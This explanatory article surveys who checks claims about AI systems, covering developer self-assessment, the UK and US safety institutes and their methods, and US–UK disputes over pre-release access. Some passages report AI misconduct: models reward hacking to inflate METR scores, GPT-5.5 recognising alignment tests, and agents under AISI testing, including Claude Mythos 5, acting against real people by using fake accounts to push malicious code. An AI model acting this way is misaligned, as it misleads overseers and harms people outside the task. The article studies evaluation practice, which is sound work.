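# Who should evaluate claims about AI systems: independent researchers, government safety institutes and evaluation bounties

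## What does it take to check a claim about an AI system?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Developers, the companies that train AI models, run evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. They also publish results, and governments, customers and journalists rely on them to judge models they cannot inspect themselves. This reliance matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. When a developer announces that a new model is safer than the last one, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

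Who should do the checking depends partly on what the checking involves, and that varies with the claim.

### Capability, safety and process claims

A capability claim is a claim that a system can do something. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a "50% time horizon" of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. The horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it, not how long the model can run. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. Such a curve can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success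 falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which p is 50%.

A safety claim is a claim that a system will not do something harmful. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives a typical example: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". Such claims are harder to establish than claims that a model can do something. One genuine success is enough to prove an ability, but no number of harmless runs can rule out a harmful response to a request that nobody tried. A safety claim can be true because the model lacks the ability, or because its training or the filters around it keep it from using an ability it has. An evaluator has to try hard to draw out the ability in the first case and to get past the training or filters in the second.

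Claims about a model's behaviour are even harder to check when the model notices it is being tested. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI recounts how Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it recognised an alignment test. Apollo found none in the comparison runs. If a model seems to know it is being watched, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it is not. The playbook does not settle how outsiders should evaluate claims about a model's tendencies.

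A process claim, such as "we tested it properly", is about what people did rather than about a model. OpenAI made one when it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its staff had retrained the model adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results and recommending changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. The assessors needed the company's records because running more test questions on the model would not have settled whether the company's own work was sound.

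### From task to score

Suppose a developer claims that its model can find bookkeeping errors. To check this, an evaluator writes a *task*, in which the model must name the invoice that put a small shop's ledger out by £412. The *environment* is where the model works, here a folder with forty invoices, the ledger and a spreadsheet program. A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator wraps it in an *agent scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. (OpenAI calls this the "harness", a word that other evaluators reserve for the system that hosts and grades a run.) *Elicitation* is the evaluator's effort to get the model to show its full ability, through clearer instructions, better tools or more computing power. *Scoring* turns the run into a number, here with a short script that checks whether the model named invoice 31, the right answer. *Interpretation*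 is working out how far that number supports the developer's claim.

A model fails a test that asks it to find an error in a set of invoices. The evaluator reads the log and sees that the scaffold stopped the run after twenty files, before the model opened invoice 31, which contains the error. When the evaluator lifts the limit and reruns the test, the same model finds the error, so the limit caused the original failure.

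Now suppose a different model passes on its first attempt. Whoever wrote the task had left a corrected copy of the ledger in a backup folder, and the model compared the broken ledger with it. The script gives full marks, but a real shop with a broken ledger would have no corrected copy, so the pass is no evidence that the model can do the job.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied up to twelve models on seven benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They gave the models between ten and a thousand times the usual allowance of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On several benchmarks, including ones for advanced mathematics and for command-line work, scores kept rising well past the point at which published evaluations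 normally stop. On others, the extra tokens made little difference. Newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate ability more with each generation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that omits how the evaluators elicited the result is only a claim about one test configuration.

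Loopholes in a test can inflate its results. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from "reward hacking", meaning that the model earned credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to score cheating changed the result by a factor of more than twenty. In June 2026 METR put its time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR does not consider its test reliable at the upper figure.

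Sometimes the tasks themselves are faulty. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the records of 13 models on a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service desk. Half of its 50 tasks had faults, such as an official answer that contradicted the airline's own policy. After the researchers dropped those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

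Even a clean score is easy to over-interpret. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), by Steph Batalis, a biochemist who writes on AI and biology, compares naming the capital of Laos unprompted with picking it out of a list that includes London, Paris and Rome, which is a different task. In the same way, a model that spots errors planted in a published laboratory protocol has not shown that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. Batalis does not think this makes the tests bad, only that they support narrower claims than readers may want to draw. The UK institute (AISI) regards independent tests as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, and considers the science too young for them to certify that a system is safe.

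### Four jobs and the candidates for them

Checking a claim about an AI system requires building a test, running it, interpreting the results and publishing them. Different organizations can do these four steps, and "independently evaluated" can refer to any of them.

The candidates are these:

- Developers routinely do all four jobs for their own models, with better access than anyone else.
- Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. AISI in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States are examples.
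- Non-profit and commercial evaluators range from METR to companies such as Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis. Some test models at a developer's invitation, others test whatever is on public sale.
- Academics mostly study released models and build benchmarks that others can reuse. In *HELM Safety* (2024), Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford ran 24 models through five safety benchmarks.
- Bounty participants are members of the public who answer an open offer of payment. An evaluation-building bounty rewards them for writing tests that meet stated criteria, a failure-finding bounty for making a system misbehave and reporting it.

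The division of these jobs varies a good deal. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, runs new models on them and publishes every result. The index that Artificial Analysis launched in *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own. METR (2026) did only the interpretation when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report containing the company's argument about the danger of its models automating research. METR also did the analysis for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it disclosed at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text before publication.

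Governments divide the work too. In a 2025 joint exercise, Kenya's safety institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

### The case against self-assessment, and the developers' reply

At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A developer that checks its own claims chooses the test, the conditions and what to report, and each choice can make the results more flattering even if nobody lies.

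Checking a claim about an AI system means checking which tests were chosen, the conditions they were run under and which results were reported. Kaiyom and colleagues complained in 2024 that developers reported results on a narrow and idiosyncratic set of safety benchmarks, citing a review that counted 102 such benchmarks since 2018, of which only 12 had been used in evaluations of leading models by March 2024. The conditions matter just as much, because the token budget can change a score considerably. A developer has every reason to allow a large budget when advertising what a model can do, but much less reason when testing for a dangerous ability. Reporting is the easiest of the three to distort, because readers won't notice that a result is missing if they never knew it existed. Outside evaluators do not always report more fully than developers. Kaiyom and colleagues pointed out that the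 UK institute had published results for five models without naming them.

Developers reply that internal teams know the system best. The Frontier Model Forum makes this case most fully in its 2025 report. The Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a developer's own safety work, and can add three things. *Confirmation* means checking the developer's evaluations by repeating them, reviewing their design or testing whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. *Robustness* means examining the same claims with methods the outsider chooses, including attempts to break the safeguards. *Supplementation* means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, for instance in biosecurity.

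The Forum notes that few organisations can rigorously check claims about AI systems, and that people who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology are scarce. Faithful replication may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI asked outsiders to examine its retraining experiments but not to repeat them, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to repeat them.

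Knowing a system well is a reason to involve the internal team, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the team has a stake in the result. The Forum's scheme does less to address that complaint than it seems to. Outside assessors choose the method only in robustness work. A reviewer confirming a methodology stays within the developer's framework and, as the Forum acknowledges, will not catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the test. Supplementation is mostly not about checking claims. In the Forum's description, developers also engage the assessors and decide when and how deeply to involve them, so developers still choose what gets checked.

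Developers had moved somewhat away from this position by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a reason for outside checks that the Forum's report hardly mentions. The company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, so someone else has to see the evidence and report on it. That October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, an arrangement known as an embedded assessment. The company still decided whether to grant such access. Axios had observed in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that safety testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

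### What independence requires

An evaluator can be outside a company and still not be independent of it. Adan and colleagues treat three conditions as necessary: freedom of judgement, the ability to run and repeat tests, and continuity. A developer's internal team usually has plenty of the last two but limited freedom of judgement. A university group may have complete freedom of judgement but no means of running the tests.

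Evaluators have freedom of judgement when they choose their methods, draw their own conclusions and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers, model access or money. The approval clause on METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report is directly relevant to this condition, whether or not OpenAI changed the report.

Kenya's institute lacked the ability to run and repeat tests in the joint exercise, at least on the public record. Adan and colleagues found the same gap for Canada, so national wealth does not fully explain it. They also examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Where African researchers designed the evaluation but did not control the computing, funding and model access behind it, they were never more than partly independent. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just twelve cases and, as Adan and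 colleagues point out, their definition of independence already includes the ability to run tests.

Continuity means the evaluator can keep working. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, ran on five short-term sources of computing support. All twelve projects relied on time-limited resources of some kind, and none of the five that benchmarked capabilities had secured computing beyond the current project. If a developer releases a new model a few months later, an evaluator whose computing credits have expired cannot test it.

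## How do government safety institutes build and run evaluations?

The United Kingdom set up the first government safety institute in November 2023, when world leaders met for the first AI Safety Summit. *Our First Year*, written a year later by Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, gives a practical reason for it. People feared that powerful models might help with cyberattacks, resist human control or manipulate whole populations. The institute's job was to measure how far models could do these things, so that governments would have evidence when they decided whether to intervene. The United States soon had an institute too, and by November 2024 ten such bodies had formed an international network.

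### What a state body can bring

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the fullest account of its methods in an October 2024 post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. AISI argues that independent evaluators can check companies' claims, help companies fix problems, improve the science of testing and keep governments informed. Any competent outsider could do most of this. The only benefit AISI attributes solely to state bodies is that they can build national security information into their tests.

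Testing whether a model would help someone attack a power grid requires knowing where real attackers get stuck, and much of that knowledge is secret. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), the institute develops its cyber scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, and its crime scenarios with the Home Office and law enforcement. It also works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A university group would struggle to get any of these bodies to share what they know about attackers.

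Money and staff also help institutes run evaluations. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. It also has no model to sell, so it gains nothing commercially from a favourable score, although a government can have its own interests in a result.

Developers have to trust an evaluator with unreleased models. To protect developers' secrets, the AI Security Institute (AISI) divides its staff into groups that see only what they need, hires people to try to break into its systems, and gives each major developer and each pre-deployment exercise a code name. Containing a capable agent during testing is a separate problem. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the open internet, which AISI disclosed in its *Incident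 Report* that August.

### From a risk to a set of tasks

AISI starts with the risks that could do the most harm, and prefers those where government has knowledge others lack and nobody else is doing the work. In 2024 it tested four things: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. By May 2025 its list of risks had grown to six and included criminal misuse and the manipulation of people's beliefs.

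A risk such as "cyber misuse" is too vague to test, so the next step is a *risk model*, a description of how something a model can do could lead to harm. For cyber misuse, the AI Security Institute and its security partners start by picking scenarios that could cause serious damage. Before writing any tests, they also define the abilities a model would need to make each scenario possible and estimate how much expertise a person would need to get those abilities out of the model.

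The team that studies autonomous systems borrowed a technique from nuclear power and aviation called fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the failures that could produce it. The team splits a worrying ability into smaller ones, maps how they depend on each other, and writes tests for each. For an AI system's ability to copy itself across the internet, this produced 50 tasks. Almost every model would have scored zero on a single test of the whole process, but the smaller tasks show which steps a model can already do and which it still fails.

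Some paths to harm, such as a model helping someone cause a mass casualty event, are too dangerous to test directly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) instead uses a safer task that requires similar skills, and asks specialists in the field to confirm that it is a fair substitute. The questions should also resemble those asked by the kind of user who poses the risk. For novices, AISI suggests taking questions from recordings of real inexperienced users.

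The AI Security Institute's test of criminal misuse is a simple example. With government partners, the institute wrote a set of requests for technical help with crime, some openly harmful and some that could have an innocent purpose. It reworded these to produce more requests and gave them all to a range of models. Another language model then classified each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test measures how often a model complies, but not whether a criminal would get anything useful out of the answer. The institute acknowledges that it covers only text and single exchanges.

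AISI keeps much of its test material private. Detailed tasks about weapons or hacking could help people who want to cause harm, and a test loses its value if a developer's model has seen the answers. AISI therefore wants "non-logging guarantees", promises that the developer will not record the questions its model receives during a test. But outsiders can't check the private tasks for the kind of faults Kirgis and colleagues found in the public airline benchmark.

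### Which models, and when

No institute can test everything, so in its first year the AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing general-purpose models. It can guess which systems will qualify from scaling laws, which describe how models have tended to become more capable as developers use more computing power to train them. AISI concedes that this approach could miss other systems that pose a risk. For example, a small model trained for one dangerous speciality would not stand out.

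AISI tests some models before release, when the developer can still make changes, and others afterwards, to see how they perform in public use and to set a baseline for new models. It would also like to test when a model overtakes the previous best, when a developer gives an existing model new tools or lets customers retrain it, and when someone outside the company invents a better agent scaffold. A better scaffold makes an unchanged model more capable in practice, so earlier evaluations of that model can go out of date.

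Time before a release is short, so AISI does as much as possible before the model arrives. Its staff write down the background, the method, the scoring rules and the headline claims they expect to make, and draft the report of results. Reviewers approve all this before anyone has used the model. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves time and makes it harder to pick a flattering or alarming way of scoring once the results are in. The preregistered plan leaves out the final prompts and settings, because staff can only tune them once they have access to the model.

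AISI also planned to save its most expensive work for models that need it:

| Tier | When AISI would use it | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | To spot possible concerns across many areas | Automated tests | A few days; one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | When tier 1 suggests a relevant jump over earlier models | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
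| 3, elevated | After a large jump or a worrying result in tier 2 | Full expert testing, sometimes studies with human volunteers | Several weeks |

Tiered testing is weakest at the first tier, because if the quick automated tests miss something, nobody orders the slower tests that might have caught it. The AI Security Institute recognised this in 2024 and said it was an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for results from the next.

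### Running and scoring the tests

AISI uses four main kinds of test, and they differ a lot in cost:

- **Question sets** put hundreds of questions to a model. Another language model grades the answers against a marking guide that experts wrote, and AISI checks its grades against those of human experts.
- **Agent tests** put the model in a scaffold and give it a job to do. Many are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Finding it proves success, so a computer can score the run.
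- **Expert red teaming** sits a specialist down with the model to see how much help they can get from it, either on the steps of a set scenario or towards a broad goal such as making a lot of money.
- **Human uplift studies** give some people an AI model and others only existing tools such as internet search, and compare how well they do on a task.

The first two are cheap enough to repeat on every new model, but AISI warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what governments care about, which is whether a person can do more harm with the model than without it, but they are too slow and expensive to run for every danger. AISI therefore uses occasional human studies to learn what level of ability is worrying, and automated tests to identify models that reach it.

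The software that runs these tests is called Inspect. A researcher supplies the tasks, the scaffold and the scoring rule, and Inspect uses them to test the model. AISI made it public in April 2024, and by that November other governments and some leading developers were using it, according to Ilott and Leung. The same month AISI released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made evaluations. In June 2026 it added an *Engineering Playbook*, which explains the rest of its testing software and links to the code that is public. The playbook is for anyone from a researcher running a first evaluation to an organisation that wants to build its own version of the institute. Public software makes it easier for a new institute to start, and it lets outsiders rerun AISI's public tests in the same way, though the private tests remain closed to them.

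Invited evaluators have their clearest advantage over members of the public in elicitation. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks developers for both the version of a model that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off and retrain the model for specific tasks. Comparing the two versions lets AISI tell whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are holding it back. AISI tunes its prompts and tools on one set of tasks and measures performance on another, because tuning on the test would inflate the score. In 2024, AISI still thought it was a long way from finding the most that a determined attacker could get a model to do.

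To interpret a score, AISI compares the model with people (experts or novices, depending on the risk) or with earlier models. Human scores depend on how much time the volunteers had, whether they could search the web and how much they cared. A comparison with an earlier model is fair only if the evaluators put similar effort into eliciting both models' capabilities.

AISI gives its results first to the people who can act on them. It reports to the developer, ideally before release, and shares its findings with British officials, the US government and national security partners. It publishes only some of them. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year but could not release everything because the results often contain sensitive material. Its most systematic publication so far is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, its first public analysis of trends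 across two years of testing. The report shows the overall direction, but readers have to trust AISI on much of the underlying evidence.

### Four results

The early joint tests with the United States mattered mostly because Anthropic and OpenAI, two competing developers, let both governments examine new models before release, though no law required it. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. They published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November, and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December 2024, as the AI Security Institute records. The o1 results are now out of date because models have changed so much.

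By April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was running much harder tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. The first was a set of capture the flag challenges, with tasks ranging from those for technically minded beginners to those for experts. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

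Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack chains many. So AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

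Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result is solid evidence that the model can finish the simulation, but it gives only a rough idea of how often. The simulated network had no defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which models industrial equipment. That run showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part.

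AISI expected that undefended networks would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. Soon afterwards, in May, a newer version of Mythos cleared both simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

The Decoder also reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber ability, measured by the length of task they can complete, was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

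Such abilities become available to anyone once an "open-weight" model has them, because anyone can download the model and run it privately, and the developer can never take it back. The most capable models are "closed", meaning people can use them only through the developer, which can monitor and ban customers. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

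AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. It then looked for closed models with similar scores and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

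The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On "The Last Ones", the DeepSeek model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then, so DeepSeek's lag there was probably longer. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, because it has few of them and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also found that safeguards barely interfered.

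GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026 or earlier, before the jump, so the estimate does not mean that an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview was due within seven months of April. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the jump. Cost may matter as much as time. At list prices, a full 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, and so may not need the better model.

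### The American institute

The US institute has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave it nine months to help developers assess and reduce risks, and in the summer of 2024 it published draft guidance on deliberate misuse, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name it still used in July 2026. By October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It remains a division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that two White House officials help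 to manage it.

CAISI's work overlaps with AISI's but has a more national focus. In July 2026 it published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, which it judged "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release but behind the US frontier. AISI had also found GLM-5.2 to be the strongest open-weight model it tested, though only on cyber tasks. CAISI's assessment also covered the developer, including its revenue and stock market value, while AISI's post is about how long defenders have to prepare. It is reassuring that the two institutes broadly agreed about the model's strength, even though they asked somewhat different questions.

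The US institute's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. According to the newsletter The Default State, a more recent executive order asks agencies to reach agreements under which developers submit frontier models for cybersecurity testing before release, with a window of thirty days. The order does not create a licence or permit. In August 2026 the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The Default State argues that large American companies are not entirely free to refuse, because they have other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

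Judging by AISI's own schedule, thirty days is enough for the first two tiers of testing. It would probably not be enough for the third tier as well if an evaluator started that tier only after seeing alarming results in the second, and the extra weeks matter most for models with such results.

### What a finding can lead to

Findings most directly lead developers to fix problems. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment evaluations. Findings can also lead to advice for other organisations. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI told organisations to install security updates promptly, control who has access to what, and keep proper logs. Findings can inform policy too. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report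 factsheet* describes AISI's findings as part of its daily dealings with AI companies, security partners and other countries.

AISI can't require a company to hand over a model, and it can't block a release if it finds something alarming. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the government's assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. The gaps it lists in British law include the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the lack of any power to restrict or halt their deployment.

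In November 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put AISI on a statutory footing, which they thought critical to the institute's power and independence. Two years later the committee found that the United Kingdom still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

A power to block would also need a rule for when to use it. By 2024 the AI Security Institute had begun to identify *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that should trigger a response, and wanted to define in advance which test results would count as crossing them. The first gap the committee identified is that there are no agreed definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. Without them, people would have to argue about how serious each alarming result is, probably with a release date approaching. British law would also have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies develop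 most of the leading models. The open-weight models in AISI's July study came from China, and the British government could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

For now, the AI Security Institute (AISI) plans to work with developers on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, as set out in its October 2026 paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. AISI says explicitly that it does not want to mandate requirements. It is acting partly because risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models. Tests shortly before release, which the institutes have spent three years learning to run, come too late for these risks.

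## Are safety institutes independent of governments and developers?

A safety institute does not have the conflict of interest that a developer has when it tests its own model. But the institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and it works for ministers who have their own plans for the AI industry. Removing one of these dependencies may not reduce the other.

### Dependence on developers

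Developers give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access to their models voluntarily, so a company that dislikes what AISI publishes about one model can decline to provide the next. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so losing access to even one company's models would leave a large gap in what AISI knows. An institute that worries about this might soften its wording, leave out a model's name or delay a report, even if nobody at the company asks it to. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because AISI already withholds much of its work on security grounds and they can't tell whether a particular result was withheld for that reason or to keep a developer happy.

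Developers that stop cooperating with AISI also lose its help in finding weaknesses in their safeguards, as well as good publicity. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both publicised their voluntary work with the British and American institutes. A company that advertises its cooperation attracts attention when it stops. When Anthropic released one model in September 2026 without giving it to AISI, the *Financial Times* reported it within about a week.

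AISI's early publications gave some reason to doubt its independence. In 2024 it published results for five models without naming them, so readers could not tell which developers had problems to fix. By 2026 it was naming the models it tested. Its August report on the agents that had acted against real people and organisations identified them as OpenAI's and Anthropic's (as summarised in MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code.

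The August report is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The tests had affected real people, so AISI could hardly have kept quiet. It also had to explain its own role, because it had deliberately given the models internet access, then its standard practice in cyber tests.

More telling evidence came in October, when AISI and Anthropic each investigated Mythos 5's behaviour and published separate reports together. Both found it the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models might have had better training or might have recognised that they were being evaluated, and only the first explanation would be to Anthropic's credit. AISI disagreed publicly on this sensitive point when it could have avoided doing so.

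Less than a month after the August report, Anthropic decided not to submit a model. Its announcement suggested that this was because the US government had a say in who received the model. The timing might look like retaliation for the report, but the report had also embarrassed OpenAI, and AISI still tested OpenAI's next major model, Astra, at the start of September.

The Cabinet Office responded to a question about the missing model by saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". This does not show that AISI is independent, since an institute could keep relations close by avoiding harsh findings. AISI's record in August and October is better evidence of its independence.

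### The White House and the British testers

AISI also depends on a foreign government. American companies train most of the models it wants to test, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of these companies to withhold their new models from it.

The policy behind the request dates from the executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing before release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the testing period from ninety days to thirty, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also envisaged that the US government would see covered models before any other "trusted partner". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that a classified threshold determines which models are covered.

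Ten days after the order, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of concern that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to comply. The government later lifted the restrictions, but by July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

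On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved American organisations only. It had not given the model to AISI, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which says this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, "as quickly as possible". Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the decision had prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

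Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

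A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official gave a second reason, "because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some force, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before defenders can find and fix them. But this is mainly a reason to delay a wide release, and giving the model to a government tester that guards it closely is a much smaller step. The US government could have pointed to the agents that attacked real targets during AISI's tests, but the reported justification does not mention them. The claim of a consistent policy fits the June order better than it fits events before September. AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, so if the US did insist on going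 first, this had not previously kept AISI from testing.

The harm to AISI depends on whether the model is on public sale. If it is, AISI can test it as any customer can, but without the unrestricted version it normally asks for, and too late for the developer to fix problems before release. AISI could not do this with Mythos 5.1, which was never on public sale.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and describes the September request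 as an order. Whether it was a request or an order may have mattered little to Anthropic, because it had seen in June what the government could do to its foreign business.

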